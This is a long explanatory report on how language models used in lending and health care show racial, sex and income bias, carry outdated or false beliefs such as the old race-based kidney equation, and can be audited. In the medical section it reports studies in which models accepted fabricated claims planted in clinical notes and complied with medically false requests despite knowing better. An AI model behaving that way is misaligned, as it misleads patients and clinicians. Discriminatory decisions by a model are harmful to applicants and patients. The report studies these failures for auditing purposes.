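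"Other", the vaguest reason on the list, gives an applicant nothing to correct or dispute. Mistral selected it for 51.3% of the minority-tract versions in Hispanic areas of New York, compared with 7.7% of the White-tract versions.

The models' reasons overlapped little with those of the real lenders, so the models were not simply copying lenders' habits. For three of the four models, the overlap was slightly smaller for the minority-tract version. Since that version was the application the lender had seen, the extra reasons were mostly not the lender's own. Agarwal and colleagues also cite research from the Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis, which found that real lenders cite collateral less often for applicants of colour than for comparable White applicants, though they use "Other" more often, as the models did.

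Instructions against bias had mixed effects on the reasons too. Without an instruction, "Other" was significantly more common for the minority-tract version in 20 of the 60 combinations of model, state and group. The count rose to 35 with the reminder of the law and 29 with the examiner's role. With the reminder, Qwen gave applicants from Black tracts in Illinois fewer reasons than it gave their White-tract counterparts, but it included "Other" in 68.1% of cases, compared with 41.7% for the counterparts.

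Agarwal and colleagues conclude that prompting is not a reliable remedy. Their results support this, but the plain instruction to ignore the neighbourhood did better than the other two. It lowered the average gap across the four models from 6.4 to 4.6 points and the count for "Other" from 20 to 15, but it also led Llama-3.1-8B to cite credit history more often for minority tracts in ten combinations, up from none.

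### What the mortgage audit can't settle

The prompt gave the minority share of the tract's population as a percentage, which comes close to stating race directly. A lender's table is more likely to contain a postcode, which the model would have to link to race itself. The audit is therefore better evidence that these models respond to racial information than that they infer race from an address.

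Lenders had denied every application in the sample, so the results don't describe mortgage applicants in general. A small influence is probably more likely to change the answer when an application is weak or borderline. The prompt also omitted credit scores, savings and employment history, so the models may have relied more on the neighbourhood. Mistral approved more than half of the applications in every combination, which suggests that it lacked the information that had led lenders to deny them.

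The income match was only approximate. If the White tracts tended to be slightly richer, part of the gap could be due to income. Agarwal and colleagues also used a different prompt format from the one the models had learned during instruction training, which could have changed how strongly the models followed the added instructions.

### Equal approvals, with group information inside the model

In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (May 2026), Tripathy and Buckmann, two Bank of England researchers writing in their own names, reached what appears to be the opposite result. They invented 1,500 pairs of mortgage applications that were identical except for the applicant's name, which was typical of either Black or White Americans. The prompt included a credit score, income, loan amount, loan-to-value ratio and county.

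Google's Gemma-3-12B approved 27.27% of the applications with White names and 27.13% of those with Black names. The name changed the decision in only 22 pairs, 12 in favor of the White name and 10 in favor of the Black name. So few changes rule out an average difference of more than about one percentage point on these applications. Approvals rose with the credit score, as they should. Tripathy and Buckmann also report equal treatment by Qwen2.5-14B and Llama-3.1-8B.

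Tripathy and Buckmann then compared each model's internal values as it processed the two versions. A language model processes a prompt in successive layers, and the average difference between Black- and White-named applications grew through most of them. Pairs of names from the same racial group produced a much smaller difference. They could also make decisions depend on race by changing the models' internal values, prompts or parameters, so the group information could affect those decisions. This evidence comes from Gemma and Qwen, since a similar intervention in Llama produced incoherent output.

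The finding that a model can discriminate after someone has interfered with it limits what equal approvals can prove. A model that ignores names when it judges mortgages may still use racial associations in another task, such as writing rules for a table. But the finding does not show that a model discriminates in normal use.

### Why both studies can be right

Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B. The model treated Black and White names alike in one study but denied more minority-tract applications in all 15 combinations in the other. At least three differences between the studies could explain why their results differ.

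The two studies used different cues. Developers train models not to discriminate by race, and tests with Black and White names have been common for two decades, so models may have learned to disregard names. They may treat a percentage in a list of financial figures as a legitimate input. Tripathy and Buckmann also supplied a credit score, which Agarwal and colleagues did not. Finally, invented applications with a wide range of credit scores probably include many clear cases, in which a small influence can't change the answer. Neither study varied these conditions separately, so nobody knows which matters most.

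Earlier audits that stated race directly did find differences. According to Agarwal and colleagues, a 2024 study by Bowen and others built 6,000 experimental applications from 1,000 real ones and found racial disparities in the decisions of OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. They also describe a 2025 study by Cook and Kazinnik that changed only the stated race of simulated applicants and found larger disparities than lenders have shown historically.

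When a model writes rules from a table, a neighbourhood's stated minority percentage is a closer comparison than applicants' names. The model receives the column names, which would include any column for minority share, but it would normally receive few applicants' names or none.

### Do larger models behave the same way?

No audit appears to have repeated the neighbourhood test on a frontier model. The nearest evidence on loan approvals comes from *Biases in the Blind Spot* (Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues, 2026), which tested seven models that were recent in 2025 on 2,500 synthetic loan applications. The study looked for attributes that changed approvals but seldom appeared in the tested models' stated reasons. A language model suggested attributes that might affect decisions and wrote pairs of applications that differed in one of them.

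The effects were small, and those for sex and ethnicity favoured the groups that people usually worry will face discrimination. Five models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, approved women 1.5 to 2.8 percentage points more often than men. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 approved applicants from ethnic minorities up to 6 points more often than other applicants. However, Gemini and two Gemma models were 2.1 to 4.8 points more likely to approve applicants who seemed proficient in English, which is a proxy for national origin. The method excludes any effect that a model states as a reason, so these figures don't measure a model's total bias.

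*MortarBench* (2026) tested newer models on another part of mortgage work and found a much larger difference. It inserted incoming payments into applicants' bank statements and asked models to identify those of foreign origin. The payments differed only in the sender's name. Gemini, Claude, DeepSeek and Kimi classified all 120 payments from people with Arabic, Hindi or Mandarin Chinese names as foreign. Across all seven models, 15.7% of payments from people with English names were classified as foreign, and GPT-5.5 classified none of them that way. The test did not measure approvals, but a wrongly flagged deposit could mean extra paperwork and delay. Any feature built on the flag, such as "number of foreign deposits", would also contain a proxy for national origin.

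### What lenders actually use

There is little public information about lenders' use of language models. Agarwal and colleagues cite an industry survey in which 38% of mortgage lenders used some form of AI in 2024. Of these, 63% relied on outside products for tasks such as sorting documents, underwriting and scoring risk. These figures cover all kinds of AI, not only language models. Freddie Mac and Fannie Mae, which buy a large share of American mortgages, have since issued rules that require lenders to document and oversee their AI systems.

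Tripathy and Buckmann report that using language models alone to predict credit risk is not standard practice, because they usually do worse than established methods on tabular data. Researchers see more promise in using them to extract features from text for a conventional predictor. No public source appears to document a lender using rules that a language model wrote from a few labeled examples.

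Such rules would probably go through lenders' existing reviews. Sharma cites interviews in which practitioners described green, yellow and red lists of variables, sorted partly by judgement and partly by correlation with protected groups. These lists can help reviewers exclude an obvious proxy, but they cover variables rather than the rules that use them. Reviewers could therefore approve housing tenure without anyone checking whether renters are in fact worse borrowers.

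### US law on protected attributes and proxies

The main federal law, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, forbids lenders to discriminate by race, colour, religion, national origin, sex, marital status or age, or because an applicant receives public assistance or has exercised rights under consumer-credit law. Basing a decision on one of these grounds is disparate treatment. If a model wrote "Sex is in [F]" as evidence against a loan, a lender that used the rule would break the law even if the association were accurate. The same is true of a rule against divorced or widowed applicants.

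Age is a partial exception. Regulation B, which implements the act, allows a scoring system to use age if the system is "empirically derived, demonstrably and statistically sound" and does not count old age against anyone. A rule that a model wrote from general knowledge and eight labelled records would probably not meet that standard.

A disparate-impact claim, by contrast, concerns a neutral policy that disproportionately harms a protected group without adequate justification. This is the usual complaint about proxies. Regulation B had recognised such claims since the 1970s, until the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), the agency responsible for it, changed the regulation in April 2026. The final rule, CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), took effect on 21 July 2026 and provides that the act does not authorise such claims.

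The CFPB argues that the act's text lacks the references to effects that the Supreme Court relied on in employment and housing law. It also fears that lenders would consider race when designing their policies in order to avoid lawsuits. Opponents, who submitted most of the roughly 64,500 comments, answered that Congress had endorsed an effects test in its 1976 reports and that a federal appeals court had accepted claims based on effects. They also argued that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision.

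Federal enforcement has moved in the same direction. The CFPB told Congress in spring 2026 that it no longer used disparate impact in supervision or enforcement (Venable, *CFPB Makes Significant Changes to Regulation B*, 2026). The Federal Trade Commission stopped using it in August (Berry, *FTC, like CFPB and others, won't enforce disparate impact*, 2026).

Courts may still disagree with the CFPB, as the law firm Greenberg Traurig notes in *CFPB Final Rule Revises ECOA Framework, Narrows Disparate Impact and Discouragement Standards*. Two civic organisations sued in Massachusetts on 29 October to block the changes, according to *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections* (Rouzer, 2026), a press release from one of the groups representing them. NCLC's *CFPB Guts Core Equal Credit Opportunity Act Protections Regulation B* describes another pending suit, in the District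 of Columbia.

If a model-written rule counts against renters, the legal claims open to a rejected applicant now depend heavily on the type of loan. Under the CFPB's reading, a car-loan applicant has a federal claim only for disparate treatment. Supporters of the change told the CFPB that this still covers a lender that intentionally uses a proxy. But perhaps nobody at the lender intended to use one, because the language model chose the condition from the column names. A lender that learned of the racial effect and kept the rule might have a weaker defense. A mortgage applicant can also sue under the Fair Housing Act, under which the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015. Some state laws also allow such claims.

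### Reasons for denial

The April changes did not change the duty to explain a denial. Regulation B requires lenders to give the specific, principal reasons, and citing internal standards is not enough. The models in the mortgage audit often chose "Other" without explanation, which would be hard for a lender to defend.

Written rules help a lender trace a denial to the conditions an applicant met. This is easy with a single small tree but harder with FeatLLM, whose 20 runs can produce 400 conditions, many of them overlapping. A specific reason such as "You rent your home" may also accurately explain why the predictor rejected someone and still rest on a false belief about renters.

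In May 2026 the CFPB removed denial reasons from the data that lenders must report on small-business loans, according to its overview page, *12 CFR Part 1002*. Outside researchers will therefore find it harder to repeat the mortgage audit's comparison of denial reasons using small-business loan data.

### European and British rules

The EU's AI Act classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, except those used to detect fraud. Their providers must manage risks, document the system, allow human oversight and meet accuracy standards. Article 10 requires measures to detect, prevent and mitigate bias in the data used to build and test the system. These duties were supposed to apply from August 2026, but an amendment postponed them to 2 December 2027, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Existing European laws on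 discrimination and data protection apply in the meantime.

A short list of rules may not be an AI system under the act, but a lender would be unwise to assume that the act doesn't apply when the rules come from a language model. The act's preamble excludes only systems that follow rules "defined solely by natural persons", and a predictor such as FeatLLM also learns its weights from data. Article 10 is awkward to apply to such a predictor because the lender can examine its eight labelled records for bias, but the belief behind a rule may come from the language model's training text, which the lender has never seen.

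Britain has no equivalent act. Its financial regulators set out principles in a 2022 discussion paper, DP5/22, which Tripathy and Buckmann summarise as a call for AI that is suitably transparent, explainable and fair. The paper is not binding, but lenders must comply with the Equality Act 2010, which prohibits indirect discrimination. This occurs when a neutral practice puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage and is not a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. A British lender that rejected renters would therefore have to justify the rule if it disadvantaged an ethnic group, even if nobody intended that result. Evidence that renters default more often would help justify it, but a language model's general knowledge would be a weak substitute for such evidence.

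## False beliefs and unequal advice in health care

False beliefs are easier to recognise in medicine than in lending. Researchers have measured many of the relationships that a language model might write into a rule about illness, and committees of doctors publish the cut-offs, whereas a lender may find little published evidence on whether renters default more often. Even in medicine, eight labelled patients may not be enough to correct a false belief.

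### Four ways to be wrong about blood sugar

A false belief in a predictor can be a wrong direction or size of effect, a wrong threshold or an outdated fact. For example, a table may have a column for fasting glucose, the level of sugar in the blood after a night without food. Doctors diagnose diabetes at 126 milligrams per decilitre (mg/dL) or more, usually after a second test.

| Form | Example | Error |
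|---|---|---|
| Wrong direction | Below 126 counts as evidence for diabetes | High glucose defines the disease |
| Wrong size | Right direction, but a coefficient near zero | Glucose has almost no influence |
| Wrong threshold | 200 or more counts as evidence for diabetes | 200 is the cut-off two hours after a sugary drink |
| Outdated fact | 140 or more counts as evidence for diabetes | American doctors lowered the cut-off to 126 in 1997 |

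A model can easily make the third error by relying on a column name. In a widely used public dataset on diabetes among Pima women in Arizona, the "Glucose" column holds two-hour values, so a model that took them for fasting values would set its cut-off far too low. An outdated cut-off is also wrong, but it was once correct, and much old text still supports it.

Labels expose some of these errors much sooner than others. A rule with the wrong direction fails on most patients. The cut-offs of 126 and 140 disagree only about patients between them. If 5% of patients are in that range, the chance that eight labelled records include none of them is 0.95⁸, or 66%. The two rules then look identical in the data, and the patients who lose out are those with early diabetes. In FeatLLM, the fitted weights can't move a cut-off either. They can only make the whole rule count for more or less. (Coefficient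 priors avoid this problem because they have no cut-offs, but they can still have the wrong direction or size.)

### Misinformation and invented numbers

Misinformation is false content in circulation, such as a web page that recommends a useless remedy. It becomes a false belief only if the model learns it. NYU Langone describes research in which a very small share of false text in the training data made harmful medical answers more likely. A prompt can also contain misinformation, such as a column description that gives the wrong cut-off.

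FeatLLM's prompt requires the model to give a figure even if it has learned only that high values are bad, so the figure may be invented, with no source. An invented 140 looks the same in the finished rule as one recalled from training data. Repeating the request helps only a little to tell them apart, because guesses can be consistent too. Zou and Liu found that even guesses about unnamed columns followed a stable pattern.

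The categories can overlap. *Multi-model assurance analysis showing large language models are highly vulnerable* (Omar, Sorin and colleagues, 2025) describes cases in which a model elaborates on a fabricated detail in the prompt.

The main test of how models handle false medical claims appeared in *The Lancet Digital Health* in February 2026. The researchers put fabricated claims into hospital discharge notes, short clinical scenarios and social-media posts. The Lancet's *Large language models and misinformation* reports that they tested 20 models with 3.4 million prompts, while Mount Sinai's press release on the same study, *Can Medical AI Lie?*, gives nine models and more than a million. One altered discharge note told patients with bleeding from an inflamed gullet to drink cold milk, and several models accepted the advice.

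Dennstädt reports in *Medical False Statements* that the source of a false claim strongly affected whether models accepted it. They accepted 8.9% of the false claims from Reddit and a higher share of those in clinical notes. GPT-4o was the least susceptible model, and models with extra medical training did consistently worse than general ones. These results concern false statements in a prompt, so they don't measure what the models had learned in training. They suggest that an error in a hospital's own data dictionary, which uses the same confident clinical language, could pass into a rule unchallenged. *When Helpfulness Backfires* reports that models sometimes comply with a medically false request even when they have the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

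### How precise and current is the models' medical knowledge?

*Performance of Large Language Models in Numerical Versus Semantic Medical Knowledge* (Avnat, Levy and colleagues, 2025) gives direct evidence that language models can get the sizes of medical statistics wrong. The researchers asked two models from 2024, GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude 3 Opus, to choose the right range for a statistic, most often the share of patients with a disease who have a certain symptom. GPT-4 answered 57% correctly and Claude 61%. Both scored about 68% on questions that asked for the most common features of a disease instead of a number. In a separate check with 100 numerical questions, four medical students and two doctors averaged 82%, against 56% for GPT-4 and 64% for Claude. Always choosing the most common answer would have scored 47%.

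Newer models probably do better, but a rule-writing prompt that demands ten conditions still gives them no "I do not know" option. When the questions offered that option, Claude chose it for more than a third of the numerical ones.

Vladika, Dhaini and Matthes (2025), in *Facts Fade Fast*, tested language models for outdated medical knowledge. They collected 512 questions on which Cochrane, an organisation that reviews all the studies of a treatment, had changed its conclusion. One question was whether long-term antibiotics prevent repeated urinary infections in children. A 2011 review found too little evidence to say, and a 2019 review found a possible small benefit. Eight models had to answer "supported", "refuted" or "not enough information". Between 32% and 41% of their answers matched the old conclusion.

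Those percentages are less alarming than they look, because a model that picked one of the three answers at random would match the old conclusion a third of the time. The wider set of 16,501 questions provides better evidence. Average scores on it were lower for every year after 2016 than for any earlier year. The models' training data ran to 2023, so missing text doesn't explain most of that decline. Vladika and colleagues searched the training text of one open model and found more mentions of older reviews than of newer ones. If repetition strengthens a model's beliefs, this imbalance favors a superseded cut-off over its replacement.

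Giving a model the new guidance helps, but does not prevent every error. Zeng, Zhan and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models show systematic failures in incorporating evolving medical knowledge*, gave 14 models an old recommendation and evidence from the updated guideline, for 1,709 revisions that included changes of threshold. The strongest model, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, recognised 98.0% of the changes. Its new recommendation was clinically correct in 91.6% of cases and included every relevant part of the change in 77.9%. Another language model graded the answers, though two clinicians who checked 300 answers from a smaller model found a similar kind of gap between these measures.

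Many of the incomplete answers left out a qualification, such as which patients a recommendation covers. A one-line rule has little room for qualifications, so it may omit them even if the model has learned them. Guidelines also sometimes withdraw a whole recommendation. *Dense Clinical Contrasts Enhance Medical Knowledge Updating in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the example of sacituzumab govitecan, which European guidelines suggested for some advanced urinary-tract cancers in 2024. The 2025 edition dropped it after the drug lost its American approval for that use.

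### Race in kidney and lung equations

Race-based medicine treats race as a biological fact that changes a diagnosis or treatment. It can be both a false belief and a social bias. The best-known example is an equation for kidney function.

Doctors estimate how well the kidneys filter blood from creatinine, a waste product of muscle. The result, called eGFR, falls as the kidneys fail. The standard equation of 2009 had the form

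eGFR = f(creatinine, age, sex) × 1.159 if the patient is Black.

The justification was a presumption that Black patients have more muscle and so produce more creatinine, as *The indispensability of race in medicine* explains. Black participants in the underlying studies did have higher creatinine on average at the same measured kidney function. The equation applied a correction based on that average difference to everyone recorded as Black, whatever their build or ancestry.

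The correction mattered most near a cut-off. An eGFR below 60 for three months indicates chronic kidney disease, and patients in the United States can start accruing waiting time for a transplant at 20 or below. A Black patient with f = 55 received an eGFR of 64, and one with f = 18 received 21, so the correction put each above the relevant cut-off. *Critical Appraisal for Racial and Ethnic Equity in Clinical Prediction Models Extension* notes that such overestimates can delay referral to a specialist and transplantation.

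In 2021 a group led by the National Kidney Foundation and the American Society of Nephrology recommended a new equation for estimating kidney function. Its developers removed race and refitted the other terms. When the Boston hospital group Mass General Brigham stopped using race in the calculation, it reclassified one in three Black patients, according to *A Health System Framework for Addressing Structural Racism*.

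The old factor could enter a predictor in at least three ways. A language model that writes code for new columns, as in CAAFE, might write the 2009 formula, which had twelve years to spread through textbooks and websites before its replacement appeared. Nobody appears to have published a test of this. The factor may already be in the table. *Enhancing end-stage renal disease outcome prediction* mainly used the 2009 equation for patient records from 2009 to 2018, because doctors had based their decisions on it at the time. The factor can also affect the labels if the outcome is a diagnosis or referral that depended on the old estimate.

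An eGFR column from those years is also an unusually strong proxy for race. If the table includes creatinine, age and sex, anyone can calculate f and divide the recorded eGFR by it. The result is 1.159 for Black patients and 1 for everyone else, so deleting the race column does not hide which patients are Black.

Lung tests have a similar history. Researchers found average differences in lung function between racial groups, and the makers of reference equations assumed these differences were normal. A Black patient could therefore have a lower reading and still count as normal. The American Thoracic Society now recommends race-neutral equations, as *Teaching Internal Medicine Residents to Critically Appraise the Role of Race* describes. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* applied race-specific and race-neutral equations to about 9,000 patients. For 13% of Black patients,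 only one of the two indicated a restrictive pattern, a sign of reduced lung volume.

### Do language models repeat race-based medicine?

In *Large language models propagate race-based medicine*, Omiye, Lester and colleagues (2023) asked four commercial models nine questions about race-based medical claims, five times each. Every model repeated a discredited claim at least once, and the answers varied between attempts. The study tested advice in prose, and the developers have since replaced the models.

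Recent tests mostly examine models' decisions rather than the claims they endorse, and pain is the most thoroughly studied case. Deb and Rodman (2024) write in *Racial Differences in Pain Assessment and False Beliefs About Race in AI* that physicians undertreat Black patients' pain in every setting. False beliefs are part of the reason. In one experiment, half of a sample of White medical students and junior doctors believed in biological differences between Black and White people that don't exist, and those who did rated a Black patient's pain lower. A language model could have learned the same bias from medical text, and GPT-2 and GPT-3 treated groups differently in an early test.

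*Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (Young and Matthews, 2026) tested 17 newer models in November 2026, including Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash. The models read 50 cases written by a clinician and six written for the study. Each case appeared with eight patients, covering four races and both sexes. The text either stated the patient's race and sex or suggested them through a name. The models rated each patient's pain from 0 to 10 and decided whether to give an opioid.

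None of the 1,386 comparisons with a White man remained significant after correction for the number of tests. On the clinician's cases, the largest difference in pain rating was 0.17 points. Six differences remained significant under a weaker correction within a single model, and all six favoured Black patients. The choice of model had a much larger effect, with the White man receiving the higher opioid dose in 6% of one model's answers and 93% of another's.

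Young and Matthews also measured how often a model changed its answer when they repeated the identical question. Changing the patient's identity altered answers only slightly more often, typically by half a percentage point. Without that baseline, ordinary variation between answers could be mistaken for bias. The evidence is weaker for opioids than for pain ratings, because the study couldn't rule out differences of more than 10 percentage points in some comparisons. It also left out the developers' largest models. A model that rates pain equally may still use the old kidney equation, which the study didn't test.

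### The same symptoms in a different patient

Audits of other decisions have found larger differences, often by income, housing or gender identity.

In April 2025, researchers at Mount Sinai, a New York hospital group, published a test of nine models on 1,000 emergency cases. They gave each case 32 patient backgrounds and collected 1.7 million recommendations. Mount Sinai's *Is AI in Medicine Playing Fair?* (2025) reports that the models recommended advanced scans more often for high-income patients and were more likely to advise low-income patients to have no further tests. *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare* adds that the models recommended mental health assessments for LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups.

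*Asymmetric sociodemographic disparity in evidence-grounded clinical AI* applied the same method in 2026 to OpenEvidence, a tool that bases its answers on medical literature and that tens of thousands of American doctors use daily. Across 100 cases and 20 patient labels, its recommendations on triage (how urgently a patient needs care), tests and treatment were consistent, but its advice on mental health screening varied with the label. It recommended screening in 9% of answers about a patient with no label, 22–24% for transgender patients and 78–87% for homeless patients. Mental illness is more common among homeless people, so some increase may be reasonable. But an increase this large, whatever brought the patient to hospital, means the advice depends little on the individual case.

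Smaller audits show how much the result depends on the model. *Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* examined three Chinese models and found that one, Qwen, suggested less pain medication for women. In one set of results from *Counterfactual Auditing of Bias in Open-Source Large Language Models for Clinical Triage* (2026), the model assigned a less urgent triage level in 18% of cases when the record mentioned stable housing, and a more urgent one in 16% when it mentioned homelessness or unstable housing. In another set, however, mentioning that a patient spoke English changed 19% of levels, so some models apparently react to any added detail.

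Most of these studies asked for recommendations on written cases, so they concern advice more than tabular prediction. The closest to tabular prediction is *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026), which used real emergency records with columns for pain, temperature, heart rate and other vital signs, plus a few words on the patient's complaint. Seven models assigned triage levels from 1 (most urgent) to 5. Each patient appeared in 12 versions, covering two sexes and six racial groups, for a total of 2,280 profiles. The table gives average levels for five of the models.

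| Model | All men | All women | White men | Native Hawaiian women |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 2.759 | 2.653 | 3.046 | 2.384 |
| GPT-4o | 3.018 | 3.064 | 3.045 | 3.000 |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 2.591 | 2.436 | 2.783 | 2.166 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 2.948 | 2.682 | 3.095 | 2.595 |
| o3-mini | 2.869 | 2.865 | 2.858 | 2.837 |

GPT-4o-mini put Native Hawaiian women two-thirds of a level ahead of White men with identical records. This is the reverse of the usual pattern in health care, and the researchers suggest that training against discrimination may have overcorrected. The bias is still harmful, because giving one patient priority in an emergency department makes others wait longer. o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash showed no significant differences. When the researchers told GPT-4o-mini to reason step by step, the gap between these two groups shrank from 0.66 to 0.23.

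In the same study, GPT-4o's accuracy on Korean hospital records rose from 0.52 with no examples to 0.72 with 40 similar past patients in the prompt. But the bias test used no examples, so it doesn't show whether labeled examples would have reduced the gaps. None of these audits examined rules that a model had written.

### When the records exaggerate a real difference

FeatLLM's rule that being a woman is evidence against heart disease has some truth, because men develop the disease more often at most ages. Doctors also miss it more often in women, and together these facts can make the rule look more accurate than it is.

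Suppose a clinic sees 1,000 men and 1,000 women. The figures are invented, but the direction of each difference is realistic.

| | Men | Women |
|---|---|---|
| Have heart disease | 300 | 200 |
| Have a recorded diagnosis | 270 | 120 |
| Recorded as healthy | 730 | 880 |

The rule has an AUC of 0.57 against the true diagnoses and 0.62 against the recorded ones. In logistic regression, the coefficient for being a man should be log[(300/700) / (200/800)] = 0.54, but the records give log[(270/730) / (120/880)] = 1.00, which has the right sign but is nearly twice as large. A language model may well start with the same exaggeration, because the studies in its training text also relied on recorded diagnoses. The clinic's data would then not correct it.

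The effect on individual patients depends on the clinic's threshold for further tests. Suppose the threshold is a predicted risk of 15%, and the predictor has learned from records that contain 90% of men's cases and 60% of women's. Suppose also that, within each sex, doctors miss the same share of cases at every level of risk. A man then reaches the threshold if his true risk is at least 0.15/0.9, or about 17%, while a woman needs a true risk of at least 0.15/0.6, or 25%. Women whose risk is between those values are not tested, so any disease they have is missing from the next set of records.

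A standard fairness check can miss all of this. Suppose the predictor flags 80% of recorded cases and 20% of unrecorded ones, for both sexes. Measured against the records, it finds 80% of ill men and women alike, so the equal opportunity gap is zero. When unrecorded cases are included, it finds 222 of 300 ill men (74%) and 112 of 200 ill women (56%), a gap of −0.18.

Objective tests reduce the problem but may not remove it. The labels in Han and colleagues' heart-disease data came from X-rays, but a doctor still had to refer each patient, so women whose symptoms nobody took seriously would not appear in the table.

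### When ignoring sex or age makes care worse

One response is to remove sex from the predictor's inputs. In the clinic above, a predictor with no other information would then give everyone a risk of 19.5%, the average in the records. This is close to women's true risk of 20%, but only by coincidence. Men's true risk is 30%, and their estimate would fall from 27% to 19.5%, which would mislead doctors about them.

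Kidney function is a clearer case for keeping sex and age. The 2021 eGFR equation dropped race but kept sex and age. A creatinine of 1.2 mg/dL gives an eGFR of about 83 for a man of 30 and about 47 for a woman of 75, because an older woman usually has less muscle and produces less creatinine. Her result would indicate chronic kidney disease if it lasted three months, while his would not. A single creatinine cut-off for everyone would either miss her disease or worry him needlessly.

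Race is a poor guide to how much muscle a person has, because racial categories are broad and many people belong to more than one. This weakens a possible defense of the old race factor, that it also stood in for muscle. A blood test for cystatin C, a protein that depends much less on muscle, can now replace some of the guesswork. For a model-written rule, it helps to ask whether the column stands for something that affects the illness or its measurement, and whether the clinic could measure that directly. Lee, Shang and colleagues likewise warn that hiding a patient's sex or race is not a simple fix, though they didn't test this.

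### Legal duties on clinical tools

American law addresses discrimination by clinical tools more directly than discrimination by most other software. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act forbids discrimination by health programmes that receive federal money, and a 2024 rule under it (45 CFR 92.210) covers "patient care decision support tools", including tools that aren't automated, such as a printed list of rules. From May 2025 the rule required hospitals and clinics to make reasonable efforts to find tools with inputs that measure race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability, and to reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. It doesn't ban such inputs. "Sex is in [F]" would plainly fall under the duty, but an eGFR column calculated with the old race factor is easier to overlook.

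The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) may also regulate the tool as a medical device. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 exempts some software for health professionals if, among other conditions, they can independently review the basis for its recommendations. Written rules fit this condition better than row-by-row predictions do, but the reviewer still has to notice that a cut-off of 140 is out of date.

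In the EU, software that informs diagnosis or treatment usually needs an outside assessment under the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. The AI Act, as adopted in 2024, treats AI in devices that need this assessment as high-risk, and separately lists emergency triage systems as high-risk. The amendment that delayed the duties for credit scoring also delayed the duties for triage systems until December 2027 and for AI in regulated products until August 2028.

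The Medical Device Regulation has an exception for devices that a hospital makes and uses itself, if no equivalent product on the market meets its patients' needs. The hospital must still meet the general safety requirements, but it doesn't need an outside assessment, and the lack of that requirement may also keep the device out of the AI Act's high-risk category. A hospital's own predictor for a rare disease, built from a few of its patients' records and a language model's rules, could qualify.

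## How to test a rule set for inherited beliefs

A rule written by a language model can be false, illegal, unsupported by the labels or harmful to one group. No single test detects all of these faults, so an audit works best when it checks for each one with a separate procedure.

The example below applies six tests to an invented rule set. A US lender has eight labelled loans, four repaid and four defaulted, and a language model has used them to write three rules.

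| Rule | Evidence for | Model's stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Savings of at least $1,000 | Repayment | Savers can absorb a setback |
| Housing is rented | Default | Renters have less stable finances |
| Marital status is divorced | Default | Divorce strains a budget |

Each rule counts for one point, and the lender approves an applicant unless the points for default outnumber those for repayment. Three of the four borrowers who repaid had the savings, compared with one of the four who defaulted. Two renters repaid and two defaulted. The only divorced borrower repaid. The labels therefore support only the savings rule.

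### Reading the rules with an expert

For each rule, a loan officer can ask what the column records, whether the direction is right, where the cut-off comes from, and whether the column is a protected attribute or a likely proxy for one.

Specific questions matter because experts often disagree on broad ones. For *Beyond Correctness*, two coders assessed 25 published comparisons. Their agreement on one broad criterion was only 0.265, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, so they replaced it with six fixed checks and coded everything again.

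In the example, the officer rejects the marital-status rule because the Equal Credit Opportunity Act forbids it, and finds no source for the $1,000 cut-off. But the rule about renters may well pass, since it sounds like ordinary banking experience. Expert reading catches only the errors that the reader can recognise, so it misses those that the reader shares with the model. The stated reasons help only partly, because a model can write a plausible reason that had no part in producing the rule.

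### Hiding the names

To find out whether a rule came from the labels or the words, the auditor replaces every column name with a neutral one such as "feature_1", replaces the categories with codes and removes the descriptions. The model then writes new rules from the same eight records. If the rules about renters and divorce disappear, they came from the words. This doesn't show that those rules are false. A sound rule about savings could disappear too, because eight records provide only weak evidence for any rule.

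The auditor should hide both the names and the task description. Grushina and colleagues found that a prompt with only one of the two can produce worse predictions than a prompt with neither, so hiding only one may change the rules for reasons unrelated to any particular belief.

A related question is whether the real names improve the predictions. Researchers often try to answer it by shuffling the names among the columns and measuring the fall in AUC. *Beyond Correctness* shows why this can mislead:

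real − shuffled = (real − neutral) + (neutral − shuffled)

Each term is a difference in AUC. Only the first term on the right measures the benefit of the real names, while the second measures the harm from the wrong names. The table gives results for TabLLM without labels.

| Dataset | Real minus shuffled | Real minus neutral | Neutral minus shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| German Credit | +0.066 | −0.003 | +0.069 |
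| Bank customers | −0.032 | +0.089 | −0.121 |
| Average of nine | +0.112 | +0.088 | +0.024 |

Comparing real names with shuffled ones can give a misleading picture of how much the real names help. On German Credit, shuffling the names lowered the AUC, yet the real names had no measurable benefit over neutral ones (the 95% interval runs from −0.047 to +0.039). On the bank data, the shuffled names happened to work better than the real ones, so that comparison hid a clear benefit of the real names. Of 18 published claims that language-model knowledge improves prediction, only one came with a control that isolates the benefit.

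The result can also depend on which numbered name each column gets. The same researchers tried 24 assignments, and the apparent benefit of the real names on German Credit ranged from −0.040 to +0.045. An auditor should therefore try several. The average benefit over the nine datasets also fell from 0.088 with no labels to 0.007 with 512, so a result at one sample size is weak evidence about another.

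### Swapping the descriptions

Swapping column names keeps the prompt more natural than hiding them. Suppose the lender's table also records whether the applicant has a listed telephone number. The auditor exchanges the labels of the housing and telephone columns, so that the telephone data appear under "housing" with the values "rents" and "owns". If the model again writes a rule against people who rent, the rule is based on the word rather than the column's contents. The auditor should swap the names as well as the descriptions, because Zou and Liu found that a meaningful name often outweighs the description beside it.

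This test shows whether a rule depends on words, not whether it is wrong. Relying on words can be reasonable when there are only eight labels. A change in the rule also doesn't prove that the original was useful.

### Reversing the labels

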